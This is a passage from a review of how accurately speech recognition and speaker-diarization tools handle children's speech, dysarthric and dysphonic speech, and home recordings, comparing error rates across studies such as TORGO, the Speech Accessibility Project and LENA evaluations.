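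DrivenData has since retrained the winning approaches on more data and released two open models, pasketti-word and pasketti-phonetic. The percentages below are their error rates on a held-out set, along with those of PhoneticXeus, a leading open model for recognizing speech sounds.

| Age | pasketti-word (words) | pasketti-phonetic (phonemes) | PhoneticXeus (phonemes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–4 | 31 | 36 | 66 |
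| 5–7 | 11 | 32 | 52 |
| 8–11 | 10 | 21 | 44 |
| 12 and over | 5 | 16 | 42 |

The word error rate drops by almost two thirds between the first two age groups, but the phoneme error rate hardly changes. A plausible reason is that five- to seven-year-olds say more predictable sentences, so the word model can get the words right even when it identifies the sounds poorly. An app could therefore work reasonably well for checking whether a six-year-old read the right words but not for checking how the child pronounced them. The oldest group's recordings are of individual speech sounds, so their result is weak evidence of how well the model would transcribe a conversation between teenagers.

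### Preschool classrooms and homes

Some smaller studies found much lower error rates at the ages where the Pasketti models do worst. *Who Said What?* (Sun, Londono and colleagues, 2024) used Whisper to transcribe audio from recorders worn by children and teachers in a preschool classroom. The word error rate was 15.0% for the children and 14.7% for the teachers.

The 15% error rate for children was measured under favorable conditions. Each child carried the recorder in the front pocket of a vest, and the rate covers only speech by the child wearing it, so every child counted was close to the microphone. The researchers also fed Whisper two minutes of audio at a time and dropped phrases that it repeated more than twice, which limits one common kind of hallucination. Above all, the study was small, with four children aged 3.8 to 4.6. One of them supplied 55 of the 85 minutes from the children's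 recorders, so the 15% is largely that child's error rate.

The near-equality disappeared when the group recorded more children. Sun, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Who Said What (WSW 2.0)?*, tested transcription on 210 minutes of audio from 11 children and three teachers, and found error rates of 23.8% for the children and 11.9% for the teachers. Some of the children were younger than before, with the youngest aged 2.8 years. These figures may understate Whisper's errors. For 75 of the 210 minutes, the experts made the reference transcript by correcting a copy of Whisper's own, so some of its mistakes may have remained.

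A newer model is not necessarily better. The second study compared how well two versions of Whisper agreed with the expert on the average length of the children's questions, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. The older version, large-v2, scored 0.80 and the newer large-v3 only 0.28, so the researchers kept the older one.

Li and colleagues report results from Long and colleagues, who recorded with cameras mounted on children's heads. In a preschool, the word error rate was 18% for children aged three to five and 12% for adults. In homes, it was 21% to 111% for children, with the highest rates for the youngest, and 30% to 37% for adults. The adults' rate more than doubled with the same kind of camera. The children's ages can't explain this increase, which points to the surroundings and to how parents talk to small children at home.

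Noise alone can have an effect of this size. Li and colleagues cite a test on two hours of home recordings of infants aged 6 to 18 months, in which most of the words must have come from adults. The error rate was 17% in the cleanest recordings, where speech was at least 12 decibels louder than the background (about 16 times as powerful), and 62% in the noisiest, where the background was between 2.5 and 8 times as powerful as the speech. Transcribing only the utterances that software judges clear enough can lower the error rate, but it leaves out the rest. *Enabling automatic transcription of child-centered audio recordings from real-world environments* reports that this method brought the average error rate below 30% with automatic segmentation.

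The technology has also improved. Li and colleagues report that the lowest error rate before Whisper was 57.8% on 15 hours of preschool recordings of three- to five-year-olds. But that corpus was far larger than Sun and colleagues' and came from different classrooms, so better technology doesn't explain all of the drop to 15% or 24%.

### Toddlers

Many vocalizations of children under about three aren't recognizable words, so researchers usually measure errors in phonemes. Li and colleagues describe a model fine-tuned on progressively younger speakers, first adults, then children aged 8 to 10, and finally toddlers aged one to four. Its phoneme error rate was still 60% on 25 hours of speech from two children in an American home study.

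Two children are too few to say much about toddlers in general, but a larger dataset gives almost the same number. *ChildVox* tests two audio-language models on the English part of TinyVox, a collection of phonetic transcriptions of children between five months and eight years old. Qwen2-Audio had a phoneme error rate of 60.2% after fine-tuning, and Audio Flamingo 3 had 95.8%. The 36% that pasketti-phonetic achieved at ages three to four suggests that better models may lower these figures, but it comes from different recordings and from children who are mostly past babbling. An error rate of 60% is too high to trust a phonetic transcript of any one utterance. Averages over many utterances could still be informative if the errors fall evenly on the sounds being compared, but that would need to be checked.

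### Same age, different error rates

Even among schoolchildren, age alone doesn't determine how accurately recognizers transcribe speech. *ChildVox* fine-tuned and tested five recognizers on MyST and on the set of autism interviews that Xu and colleagues used. The children in the interviews were close in age to the MyST pupils, who were in grades 3 to 5.

| Fine-tuned model | WER on MyST (%) | WER on autism assessments (%) |
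|---|---|---|
| Whisper-Large | 14.8 | 40.2 |
| Parakeet | 15.8 | 45.6 |
| Whisper-Small | 15.9 | 59.9 |
| WavLM-Large | 16.6 | 59.3 |
| Whisper-Base | 17.0 | 55.9 |

The best and worst models differ by about two points on MyST but by almost 20 on the assessments. MyST has more than 200,000 utterances on a fairly narrow subject, whereas the assessment data consist of 352 segments from 180 children talking about emotions and social difficulties. About half of these children had an autism diagnosis, and most of the others had another developmental or psychiatric condition. Xu and colleagues found more transcription errors for the children with more severe autism symptoms. The amount of training data, the topic and the children's conditions all differ between the two datasets, so we can't tell from these results how much each one matters.

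Some newer models can fail in ways that word error rate describes badly. Audio Flamingo 3 had an error rate of 27.4% on a subset of MyST, compared with 13.3% for Qwen2-Audio. When one pupil explained that an electromagnet would be impossible without electricity, Audio Flamingo 3 returned a short, fluent and false summary instead of a transcript: "The electromagnet is not working."

The benchmark has no transcription results for commercial models. The researchers compared Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash with their own models on only five classification tasks, such as judging whether a child pronounced "r" correctly, using datasets they could send to an outside company without breaching a licence. Anyone who wants to test a commercial recognizer on restricted recordings of children faces the same licence limits, so independent figures for the products that schools and clinics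 might buy are hard to produce.

The measured gap between children and adults also depends on which adults a study uses. *Reading Miscue Detection in Primary School through Automatic Speech Recognition* (2024) gives Whisper's error rate as 9.8% for Dutch children and 6.7% for Dutch adults, but the two groups come from different collections, recorded for different purposes. Flasterstein and colleagues cite a benchmark of commercial products on difficult adult conversations in which error rates ran from 11% to over 60%. A firm answer would require recordings of children and adults saying comparable things in the same conditions, as The Learning Agency's *Finetuning ASR Models for Child Voices* points out. The preschool recordings come closest, since the teachers and children shared a room and wore the same recorders. In the larger of Sun and colleagues' two studies, the children's error rate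 was twice the teachers'.

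## How accurately do recognizers transcribe dysarthric and dysphonic speech?

The same recognizer can transcribe a person with mild dysarthria almost as accurately as a healthy adult but get more than half the words wrong for someone with severe dysarthria. Published error rates also depend on the patients in the dataset, what they were asked to say, and whether the recognizer had trained on similar speech. Researchers have studied dysphonia much less, and the existing results don't support a firm error rate.

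### Eight commercial systems on one small corpus

In *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech*, Ali Alsayegh and Tariq Masood sent the same recordings to eight commercial services on 17 and 18 September 2025, using default settings. Four were conventional recognizers and four were multimodal language models, which accept audio as well as text.

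The recordings came from TORGO, whose eight patients have cerebral palsy (five people) or ALS (three). Alsayegh and Masood kept only utterances of at least three words, which left 732 out of 3,154. They capped the error rate of each utterance at 100% and then averaged over utterances. These are the word error rates in per cent:

| System | Mild (2 speakers) | Moderate (2 speakers) | Severe (4 speakers) |
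|---|---|---|---|
| AssemblyAI | 1.7 | 18.2 | 51.8 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 1.6 | 17.7 | 52.9 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 17.9 | 60.1 |
| Deepgram Nova-3 Medical | 3.1 | 23.8 | 63.9 |
| Deepgram Nova-3 | 2.8 | 21.8 | 64.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.3 | 22.5 | 65.7 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 1.4 | 25.5 | 66.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.6 | 31.6 | 68.8 |

GPT-4o, a large language model, had the lowest error rate on mildly impaired speech, but on severely impaired speech its error rate was higher than AssemblyAI's and Whisper's. The ability to predict likely sentences seems to help only when the audio is clear enough to narrow down the choices. Deepgram's medical version, which is meant for clinical vocabulary, did no better than the ordinary one, probably because these patients' words aren't unusual.

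Error rates varied widely even among speakers in the severe category, averaging 49.3% across the eight systems for one speaker and 77.5% for another. Results for severe speech also varied from sentence to sentence. The systems transcribed 9.9% of these utterances perfectly and had the maximum error rate of 100% on 27.8%. An error rate of 53% therefore doesn't mean that about half the words in every sentence are wrong.

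Some incorrect transcripts are still fluent. GPT-4o transcribed "The misguided souls have lost their way" as "The soldiers have lost." Gemini 2.5 Flash once returned about 4,019 words for an eight-word sentence, which would be an error rate of more than 50,000% without the cap.

A transcript with many wrong words might still convey the speaker's meaning, so Alsayegh and Masood also measured BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the meanings of two texts. Only 23 of the 1,857 transcripts with a word error rate of 50% or more scored at least 70 out of 100, so in this corpus a high word error rate nearly always meant that the message was lost too.

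### What the TORGO figures leave open

Four people are a weak basis for any claim about severe dysarthria, and one of them supplied only 20 utterances. The speakers also didn't all read the same sentences. The severity labels come from the corpus rather than a standard clinical test, and other researchers apply them differently. *Robust Cross-Etiology and Speaker-Independent Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (Singh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts one of the two moderate speakers as mild. Moving that speaker to the mild group would raise Whisper's error rate on mild speech from 1.6% to about 6.5%.

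TORGO includes seven healthy speakers, but Alsayegh and Masood didn't score them, so there is no baseline from the same microphones and sentences. The low error rates for the two mild speakers suggest that the recordings cause few errors.

Recognizers do badly on very short utterances, so leaving out those of one or two words probably made the systems look better. *EasyCall corpus* (Turrisi, Braccia and colleagues, 2021), an older Italian study, tested speech recognition from Microsoft and IBM on short phone commands such as "end call", spoken by 12 patients and 11 healthy people. One system had a word error rate of 61.9% for the patients and 6.6% for the healthy speakers. The other system's rates were 135.3% and 27.4%.

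Error rates were high even for the eight of 12 patients whom a neurologist had rated as mild. With the better system, their rates averaged 47.5%, and the lowest was 25.2%, above the highest rate for any healthy speaker (17.5%). Turrisi and colleagues scored the output against the command the patient was trying to say, so a patient's own mistake counted as the software's error. The systems are also old, but *Latent Phrase Matching for Dysarthric Speech* (2023) reports a similar gap for Apple's recognizer on phrases from the same collection, with error rates of 53.4% for the patients and 8.7% for the control group. The 1–2% error rate for mild dysarthria in TORGO therefore should not be assumed to hold for voice commands without a new test.

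### Transcripts in the wrong language

GPT-4o did worse than Whisper on severe speech partly because it sometimes produced text that wasn't English. When one speaker said "Usually minus several buttons", it returned "Lygau mae sawl bacyns", which looks like Welsh. Alsayegh and Masood found this language drift in 38 of GPT-4o's 284 transcripts of severe speech and in 54 of GPT-4o Mini's. The Gemini models drifted at most twice in any condition.

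Language drift is a type of hallucination in which a multilingual model continues fluently in the wrong language. The model has to identify the language as well as the words, and very distorted English may fit the sound patterns of another language about as well as those of English.

Unlike conventional recognizers, multimodal models accept a prompt, a written instruction given alongside the audio. Alsayegh and Masood tested three prompts. In the longest, they told the model to expect slurred English, transcribe it word for word and not guess at unclear words. With this prompt, GPT-4o's error rate on severe speech fell from 60.1% to 52.9% and GPT-4o Mini's from 66.0% to 55.3%. Removing the sentence about guessing made almost no difference, and a short request for a verbatim English transcript worked nearly as well. The improvement probably came from asking for English, which all three prompts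 do.

With any of the prompts, 11 or fewer transcripts drifted. By a rough calculation, this reduction in drift can explain most of the gain. If GPT-4o's 38 drifted transcripts each had an error rate of 100%, the other 246 averaged about 54%. Replacing the drifted transcripts with ones at that rate would lower the overall error rate by about six points, and the actual drop was seven.

Prompting didn't consistently help the Gemini models. On moderate speech, the longest prompt raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's error rate from 22.5% to 27.1%. On severe speech, no multimodal model had an error rate below 50% with any prompt.

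In *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition*, Moure, Pokel and colleagues (2026) tested whether the information clinics often have about a patient helps models transcribe the patient's speech. They gave ten models the speaker's diagnosis and clinicians' ratings of features such as imprecise consonants, slow rate and breathiness. This information did not really help. For one model, Voxtral Small, the full clinical description raised the error rate from 13.9% to 18.9%. A description of the wrong patient gave 19.0%, and unrelated text of the same length gave 17.0%, so the model was reacting mainly to the extra text and hardly at all to what it described.

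Only Audio Flamingo 3 seemed to improve much with a prompt. Without one, it often described the audio instead of transcribing it, and any clear instruction stopped that. Moure and colleagues also saw models switch to German or Chinese on severely distorted speech, so language switching isn't limited to OpenAI's models.

### The Speech Accessibility Project

The largest source of evidence on dysarthria is the Speech Accessibility Project, which the University of Illinois runs with Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft. People with Parkinson's disease, ALS, cerebral palsy, Down syndrome or a past stroke record themselves at home on their own devices. They read voice-assistant commands and longer sentences aloud and answer open questions. Until 2023, the largest public English collection suited to repeatable tests had 22 hours of speech from 16 people.

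The Speech Accessibility Project held a competition in 2025 with about 415 hours of speech from 524 people, and 22 teams submitted valid entries (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025, *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge*). The organizers tested the entries on speakers and text that weren't in the training data. The best entry had a word error rate of 8.11%. Whisper large-v2, as OpenAI released it, had 17.82% on the same recordings, and the newer large-v3 had 22.81%.

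The scoring was fairly generous. The organizers compared the software's output for each utterance with two reference transcripts, one with hesitations and self-corrections and one without, and used the lower error rate. They also capped the error rate for each utterance at 100%.

The error rate is 8% here but more than 50% for severe speakers in TORGO, for two main reasons. The winning team fine-tuned its recognizer on the project's recordings, while the commercial systems had no special preparation, which explains the drop from about 18% to 8% within the competition. The remaining difference comes mostly from differences between the speakers. Across all 732 TORGO utterances tested, including those from mildly affected speakers, Whisper's error rate was about 27%, much closer to the 18–23% that its versions scored in the competition.

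Most of the competition's recordings date from a period in 2023 when the project was recruiting only people with Parkinson's disease, who account for about three quarters of the speech. Many of the recordings are easy to understand. Speech-language pathologists rated some of them from 1 (typical) to 7 (severe), and the intelligibility ratings are heavily concentrated at 1 (Jia, Tu and colleagues, 2026, *Augmenting Dysarthric Speech Severity Assessment with MOS Supervision*). In *Time vs. Layer* (2026), people with Parkinson's disease made about 80–90% of the rated recordings used.

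Moure and colleagues tested 25 systems on 11,218 rated recordings from the project. The best unadapted system, Qwen3-ASR, had a word error rate of 13.4%, and Whisper large-v3 had 14.4%. Fine-tuning Voxtral Small lowered its error rate from 13.9% to 6.7% on speakers who weren't in the training data.

| Clinicians' rating | Utterances | WER after fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mild (1–2) | 7,304 | 3.1 |
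| Moderate (3–4) | 3,893 | 13.1 |
| Severe (5–7) | 21 | 61.6 |

Severe speech makes up 0.2% of these utterances, compared with 39% of the TORGO test. Weighting the three error rates by TORGO's mix of severities raises the average from 6.7% to about 29%. The comparison is rough because the two collections define severity differently and the severe error rate comes from only 21 utterances. Even if a model halved its average error on this corpus, we would learn little about how it handles severe dysarthria.

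### A harder test in 2026

The project's second competition had a very different mix of patients. Its hidden test sets include 66 people with ALS, 58 with cerebral palsy, 32 with Down syndrome, 24 who had had a stroke and only 13 with Parkinson's disease. *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech* (Nguyen, Dinh and Phan, 2026) describes one team's entries. The best entry had a word error rate of 11.7% on the first hidden test set, compared with 21.5% for the organizers' baseline.

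That is higher than the previous year's 8.11%, although both teams fine-tuned the same public recognizer, Parakeet TDT 1.1B. Nguyen and colleagues also had about 950 hours of training speech, nearly three times as much as the organizers supplied in 2025. The most likely reason for the higher error rate is that the speakers were harder to understand.

Their experiments also show that testing a recognizer on sentences from its training data makes it look more accurate than it is. Participants in the project often read the same sentences. For speakers the model had never heard, the character error rate was 2.6% on sentences in its training data and 6.4% on new ones. Before fine-tuning, the recognizer had done worse on the familiar sentences (16.2% against 9.9%), so they were not easier in themselves. The 2025 competition avoided the problem by removing repeated sentences from the test.

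### How steeply errors rise with severity

Nguyen and colleagues sorted 124 people into four groups by how many errors Whisper made on their speech, and then scored Parakeet before and after fine-tuning. These are character error rates on new sentences, which run lower than word error rates:

| Group | Speakers | Before fine-tuning (%) | After fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 37 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
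| Moderate | 38 | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| Severe | 23 | 17.0 | 10.9 |
| Very severe | 26 | 51.9 | 30.6 |

Fine-tuning removed a larger share of the errors in the worst group (41%) than in the mildest (20%), but it still left almost a third of the worst group's characters wrong. Singh, Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern with a version of Whisper they fine-tuned on speakers with Parkinson's disease. Its word error rate was 7.1% for speakers with the least severe dysarthria and 30.5% for those with the most severe.

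Both studies defined severity by the errors of another recognizer. Speakers who are hard for one recognizer tend to be hard for others, so errors were bound to rise somewhat with severity, and the results provide little evidence about whether a clinician's judgement predicts errors. *Latent Phrase Matching for Dysarthric Speech* avoids this problem by using a speech-language pathologist's grades of 32 people's dysarthria. The rank correlation between these grades and the error rate of Apple's recognizer for each person was 0.76, where 1 would mean that the two orderings match perfectly. A clinician's severity grade is therefore a good predictor of errors, though with exceptions.

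Comparisons between people can't rule out other differences, such as accent or microphone, so Tomanek, Seaver and colleagues (2022), in *An Analysis of Degenerating Speech Due to Progressive Dysarthria on ASR Performance*, compared recordings of the same four people with ALS over periods of several months to more than a year. Two pathologists rated the severity of the dysarthria at each stage. The researchers kept only phrases of three to five words so that length couldn't affect the comparison. As speech deteriorated, error rates rose for all four people with a recognizer trained on 162,000 hours of typical speech, with one adapted to many impaired speakers, and with models personalized on each person's early recordings.

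Dysarthria can worsen quickly. One of the four people went from mild to profound dysarthria in about a year, and another went from moderate dysarthria to being unable to articulate speech in roughly half a year. Tomanek and colleagues chose these people because both their dysarthria and the recognizer's errors had worsened, so the study can't show how often this happens. Still, a clinic that follows a patient with ALS can't assume that a tool will stay as accurate as it was at the first visit.

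Error rates depend on the speaking task as well as the speaker. Singh, Wang and colleagues tested people with Parkinson's disease and found word error rates of 7.9% on voice-assistant commands, 8.1% on sentences read aloud and 19.3% on spontaneous answers. Some answers lasted up to two minutes. Whisper processes audio in 30-second windows and tended to hallucinate on longer recordings, even after the researchers cut them into pieces. People with Parkinson's disease are also often harder to understand when they speak freely than when they read. Clinicians usually want to hear spontaneous speech, so error rates on read sentences will tend to be too optimistic for their purposes.

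### Does the cause of the dysarthria matter?

Error rates differ between diagnoses, but it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the diagnosis and how much from severity. Nguyen and colleagues give character error rates for 41 people who weren't in the training data:

| Cause | Speakers | Whisper large-v3, unadapted (%) | Parakeet, fine-tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's disease | 11 | 8.0 | 4.8 |
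| ALS | 10 | 11.6 | 5.0 |
| Cerebral palsy | 9 | 19.6 | 8.5 |
| Down syndrome | 7 | 15.1 | 7.0 |
| Stroke | 4 | 20.8 | 8.6 |

The figures are very uncertain because each row covers so few people. Whisper's 95% interval runs from 11.9% to 30.8% for cerebral palsy and from 6.8% to 41.7% for stroke. The people with cerebral palsy may simply have had more severe dysarthria than those with Parkinson's disease.

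Moure and colleagues offer some evidence that diagnosis itself affects recognition accuracy. When they compared people by clinicians' ratings within each diagnosis, errors rose most steeply for cerebral palsy and Down syndrome once the rating passed 2. A recognizer may therefore do worse for a person with cerebral palsy than for a person with Parkinson's disease who has the same rating.

The condition with the most training data doesn't always have the lowest error rate. In the 2025 competition, unadapted Whisper had similar error rates on Parkinson's disease (17.1%) and ALS (16.9%). The five best entries averaged 10.1% on Parkinson's disease and 7.4% on ALS, improving more on ALS even though Parkinson's disease dominated the training data. Zheng and colleagues think the ALS speakers in the test may have been more alike. The speakers with Parkinson's disease varied a great deal, and in the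 dataset as a whole some participants stuttered in very long runs or spoke extremely fast or slowly.

A model trained on dysarthria from one cause may not work well on dysarthria from another. Singh, Wang and colleagues tested their Parkinson's version of Whisper on TORGO, whose patients have cerebral palsy or ALS, and got a word error rate of 39.6%, which they describe as a surprising degree of generalization. But unadapted Whisper large-v3 did better for all eight speakers in Alsayegh and Masood's test. For the speaker both studies call moderate, the word error rate was 42.6% with the Parkinson's version and 22.8% without adaptation.

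The results aren't fully comparable, because Singh, Wang and colleagues used Whisper medium, a smaller model, and the two teams selected and scored utterances differently. Without a result for the medium model before fine-tuning, we can't tell whether training on Parkinson's speech made it more or less accurate on the TORGO speakers. A developer who has tested a tool only on Parkinson's speech has little basis for calling it suitable for dysarthria in general.

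### Dysphonia

The acoustics suggest that dysphonia should cause fewer word recognition errors than dysarthria of similar severity, but very few studies have tested recognizers on dysphonic speech.

An early one is Muhammad, Mesallam and colleagues (2011), *Formant analysis in dysphonic patients and automatic Arabic digit speech recognition*. They trained a recognizer of the kind common before neural networks on 40 healthy people saying the Arabic numbers from one to ten. They then tested it on ten other healthy people and on 62 patients with one of six voice disorders. The recognizer got every number right for the healthy speakers. For the patients, the share of numbers it got right was much lower:

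| Disorder | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Nodules (swellings on both vocal folds) | 84.5 |
| Cyst in a vocal fold | 75 |
| Stomach acid reaching the larynx | 64 |
| Polyp (a growth, usually on one vocal fold) | 61 |
| Spasmodic dysphonia (a strained voice that breaks off) | 60 |
| Sulcus vocalis (a groove along the vocal fold) | 56 |

The paper gives its highest rate as 84.5% in several places in the results, but as 82.5% in the conclusion. Either way, the rates are poor for a task with only ten possible answers. Each rate is also the best from several settings for that disorder, so a recognizer with one fixed setting would have done somewhat worse.

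Hoarseness may not be the only reason for the gap. The healthy test speakers came from the same database as the training speakers, while hospital staff recorded the patients separately in a sound-treated booth, and recognizers of that period were sensitive to such differences. The results after treatment also suggest another cause. Sixteen patients had surgery or medication, and their recognition rates rose by only three to six points, for example from 62% to 65% for the acid reflux group. If the voice disorder had caused most of the errors, successful treatment should have removed more of them. But Muhammad and colleagues don't report how much the patients' voices improved, so many may still have been hoarse.

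They link the errors to unstable formants, since the first formant varied a lot in patients with sulcus vocalis and polyps and much less in patients with nodules. The acid reflux group doesn't fit this explanation, because its first formant varied about as little as the nodules group's, yet the recognizer's accuracy on numbers was 20 percentage points lower for the reflux group.

Modern recognizers are far better, but the newest evidence comes from a single person. Giaimis, Katkov and colleagues (2026), in *ASR Personalization in Pathological Voice*, used 22 minutes of speech from an Italian woman whose diagnosis they couldn't disclose. The harmonics-to-noise ratio compares the energy of the voice's regular vibration with the energy of the noise. Hers was 1.3 decibels, or about 1.4 to 1, while the median for 500 recordings of other women from a public collection was 12.2 decibels, or about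 17 to 1. Differences in recording quality may account for part of this gap, but three other measures of voice quality also pointed to dysphonia.

The researchers ran four sizes of Whisper on her speech, first as released and then after personalization on her other recordings. These are the word error rates:

| Whisper model | Unadapted (%) | Personalized (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 68.8 | 53.8 |
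| Base | 46.2 | 35.0 |
| Small | 23.2 | 19.6 |
| Medium | 12.2 | 10.4 |

Choosing a larger model helped her much more than personalization did. Going from the tiny to the medium model cut the error rate by 56.6 points, while personalizing the medium model cut it by only another 1.8. The medium model still had an error rate of 31.4% on her recordings shorter than 3.5 seconds, and personalization didn't change that. There were only 21 such recordings, but the result is consistent with the trouble recognizers have with short utterances from children and people with dysarthria.

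Giaimis and colleagues didn't run Whisper on healthy Italian speakers reading the same sentences. Whisper would surely make some errors on a healthy voice too, so the study can't show how much of the 12.2% error rate was caused by the speaker's voice disorder.

It is also unclear whether severity predicts errors in dysphonia as it does in dysarthria. Muhammad and colleagues attribute the low score for sulcus vocalis to the voice usually being more severely affected than with nodules, because the groove can reach deep into the vocal fold. That is a reasonable guess, but they didn't rate the severity of any patient's voice. A study of one woman can't answer the question either. Answering it would require hoarse speakers, rated by clinicians from slight to severe, to read the same sentences as healthy speakers into the same microphone, with people who also have dysarthria left out or analysed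 separately.

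## Can the tools tell the child or patient from the other speakers?

Most recordings behind the error rates for dysarthric speech contain one person talking alone. A therapy session or family dinner contains several, so software must also work out which speech belongs to the child or patient. When a recording has one child and one adult, a model trained on similar sessions attributes only one or two words in a hundred to the wrong person. General-purpose diarization programs, which label who spoke when, can fail almost completely on small children, and day-long home recordings remain difficult even for systems built to handle such recordings.

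### Grouping pieces of speech by voice

The traditional method finds the speech first and then sorts it by voice. Flemotomos and colleagues used it on sessions at a university counselling centre. A neural network gives each short frame of audio a probability of containing speech. The program joins stretches of speech that lie less than half a second apart and cuts the result into equal pieces. A second network turns each piece into a speaker embedding, the list of numbers that describes a voice. The program then scores every pair of embeddings:

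score = log [ P(both embeddings | one speaker) / P(both embeddings | two speakers) ]

To estimate these probabilities, engineers measure how much one person's embeddings vary and how much different people's embeddings differ. A positive score means that one speaker explains the two pieces of speech better than two speakers would. Clustering starts with each piece in its own group and repeatedly merges the two most similar groups. Flemotomos and colleagues made it stop at two groups, one for the therapist and one for the client. If the number of speakers is unknown, the program has to stop at a set level of similarity instead, and a poor choice of level gives too many speakers or too few.

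To decide which group was the therapist, the program used two language models, one trained on therapists' words and one on clients'. It gave each group the role whose model better predicted that group's transcript. When the speaker labels came from the human transcripts, this method assigned the roles correctly in every test session.

These sessions give a baseline for adults talking in a clinic. The diarization error rate was 21.0% on one set of 20 sessions and 17.7% on another set of 92, ignoring errors within a quarter of a second of a boundary. Confusion between the two speakers accounted for only seven or eight percentage points of the error. Most of the rest was false alarms, because the program bridges pauses of up to a second within a turn to give the recognizer longer passages.

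The averages hide some complete failures. In a handful of sessions, confusion exceeded 45%, hardly better than assigning each piece at random, although the human transcribers had noticed nothing wrong with the audio. In seven sessions, the program also got the roles wrong. The system dates from 2021, and newer ones probably do better on adults.

### Short answers and people talking at once

Settings that suit adult therapy can work badly for a small child. If a child answers "yes" 0.3 seconds after a question, the counselling system would join the question and answer into one stretch of speech. A piece cut from the end could contain both voices, and its embedding would describe neither person well. Even with adults, the system often missed one-word turns such as "yeah" and "right", and the number of utterances it found for each therapist correlated at only 0.48 with the human count.

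The system's safety check would also need changing. It rejects a session if either person has less than 10% of the talking time, and it rejected 16 of the 112 test sessions. A shy child could easily talk that little, so it would reject some recordings that the software had divided correctly by speaker.

Methods that assign each piece of audio to one person miss a speaker when two people talk at once. Newer end-to-end models replace clustering with a single network trained to label each frame. Some of them label each speaker separately as talking or not, so they can detect two people at once. Others label each frame as child, adult or silence, so they still miss a speaker when speech overlaps.

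Xu and colleagues tested how overlap affects their joint model, which outputs words and speakers together, by shifting 505 pairs of neighbouring child and adult utterances from autism interviews so that they overlapped. For the larger version of the model, the diarization error rate was 15.5% without overlap, 21.9% with 0.2 seconds of overlap and 39.4% with a full second. The share of words that the model left out rose from 6.2% to 23.3%. They had trained the model only on speech without overlap, so training it on overlapping speech might reduce these errors. Their main test sets also exclude overlapping speech, so error rates in real sessions are probably higher than on those sets.

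### LENA and the mother's voice

LENA (Language Environment Analysis) is the best-known tool for home recordings. The child wears a recorder in a vest, and software labels who is speaking. Researchers and city programmes use it to estimate how many words adults say around a child. The software describes each kind of sound with a statistical model of its frequencies, a much older technique than the neural networks in current diarization systems.

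Lehet, Arjmandi and colleagues (2020), in *Circumspection in using automated measures*, compared LENA's labels with those of human listeners for every tenth of a second of sampled audio from 23 families. The children were 4 to 34 months old, and many were at risk of language delay because of hearing loss. On average, LENA correctly classified 67% of adult speech, with a range of 45% to 82% across families. Its accuracy depended on who was talking and to whom:

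| Speaker and listener | Labelled as adult speech (%) | Labelled as a child (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Woman to adult | 72 | 3 |
| Woman to child | 64 | 14 |
| Man to adult | 73 | 1 |
| Man to child | 76 | 4 |

Adults often raise their pitch and slow down when they talk to small children. This moves a woman's voice towards the child's range and a man's towards a woman's. LENA relies heavily on pitch and duration to tell speakers apart, and it labelled 20% of men's speech to children as a woman's. Mistaking the mother for the child matters more for clinicians, because it makes the mother seem to talk less and the child more.

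LENA also reports an adult word count, which was 47% too high on average. The median error was 31%, and results for individual families ranged from 17% too low to 208% too high. LENA missed a third of adult speech, but it also labelled 8% of all other audio as adult speech, which partly explains the overcount. There was almost three times as much other audio as adult speech, so these false labels added up to about 22% of the true amount of adult speech.

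That doesn't explain the whole excess. Across all the families, LENA labelled about 10% less time as adult speech than the true total, because it missed more adult speech than it wrongly added. Lehet and colleagues found that it also counted too many words in speech it had labelled correctly, especially when women talked to children. The human listeners counted only intelligible words, which may account for some of the difference.

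LENA correctly labeled only 36% of the vocalizations made by the child wearing the recorder and assigned 30% to another child. Lehet and colleagues designed their study to assess adult speech, so these figures are less certain than those for adults.

*Scientists sound warning about use of autism speech detector* (Zeliadt, 2019) describes a study in which two teams used LENA with autistic children aged 5 to 18. One team recorded 15 minimally verbal children during diagnostic evaluations, and the other recorded 36 children with a range of verbal abilities, at home and in a clinic. Both found that LENA detected less than half of the children's utterances, mostly because it mistook their voices for adults', and that it did worse with older children. An adviser to the LENA Foundation told Zeliadt that the system isn't set up for children older than four. The children in the study were therefore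 outside its intended age range, and autism needn't be the cause of the errors.

LENA's accuracy also varies across other evaluations. *Fifteen Years of Child-Centered Long-Form Recordings* (Peurey, Lavechin and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 33 evaluations. Precision, the share of LENA's labels that are right, averaged 59%. Recall, the share of the true speech that it finds, averaged 64% but ranged from 11% to 80% in individual studies. Researchers can't assume that an accuracy figure from one group of families applies to another.

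### Why the open alternative stopped improving

The main open-source alternative to LENA is the Voice Type Classifier, released in 2020. For each moment, it estimates separately whether the child wearing the recorder, another child, a woman or a man is vocalizing. Researchers evaluate it with the F-score, which combines precision (P) and recall (R):

F = 2PR / (P + R)

If software finds 60% of a child's speech, and 90% of the speech it labels as the child's really is, its F-score is 72%. When the classifier came out, its F-score was 14 points higher than LENA's for the child wearing the recorder and 20 points higher for women, but only four points higher for other children.

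Kunze, Métais and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Automated Processing of Speech from Child Wearables*, describe three years of attempts to improve it. Their best new version replaces the part that analyses the sound with the encoder from a small Whisper model. To see how much improvement was possible, they also scored a second human annotator against the first. These are the F-scores in per cent on the same 20 hours of recordings:

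| Voice | Original classifier | Whisper version | Second human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child wearing the recorder | 68.2 | 68.4 | 79.7 |
| Other children | 30.5 | 20.6 | 60.4 |
| Men | 41.2 | 56.7 | 67.6 |
| Women | 63.7 | 68.9 | 71.5 |
| Average | 50.9 | 53.6 | 69.8 |

The new version identifies men's speech much better than the old one did, and women's speech almost as well as a human does. It is no better at identifying the child whom researchers usually want to study, and it is worse at identifying other children. The human scores are far from 100%, since trained listeners often disagree about who is making a sound on these recordings.

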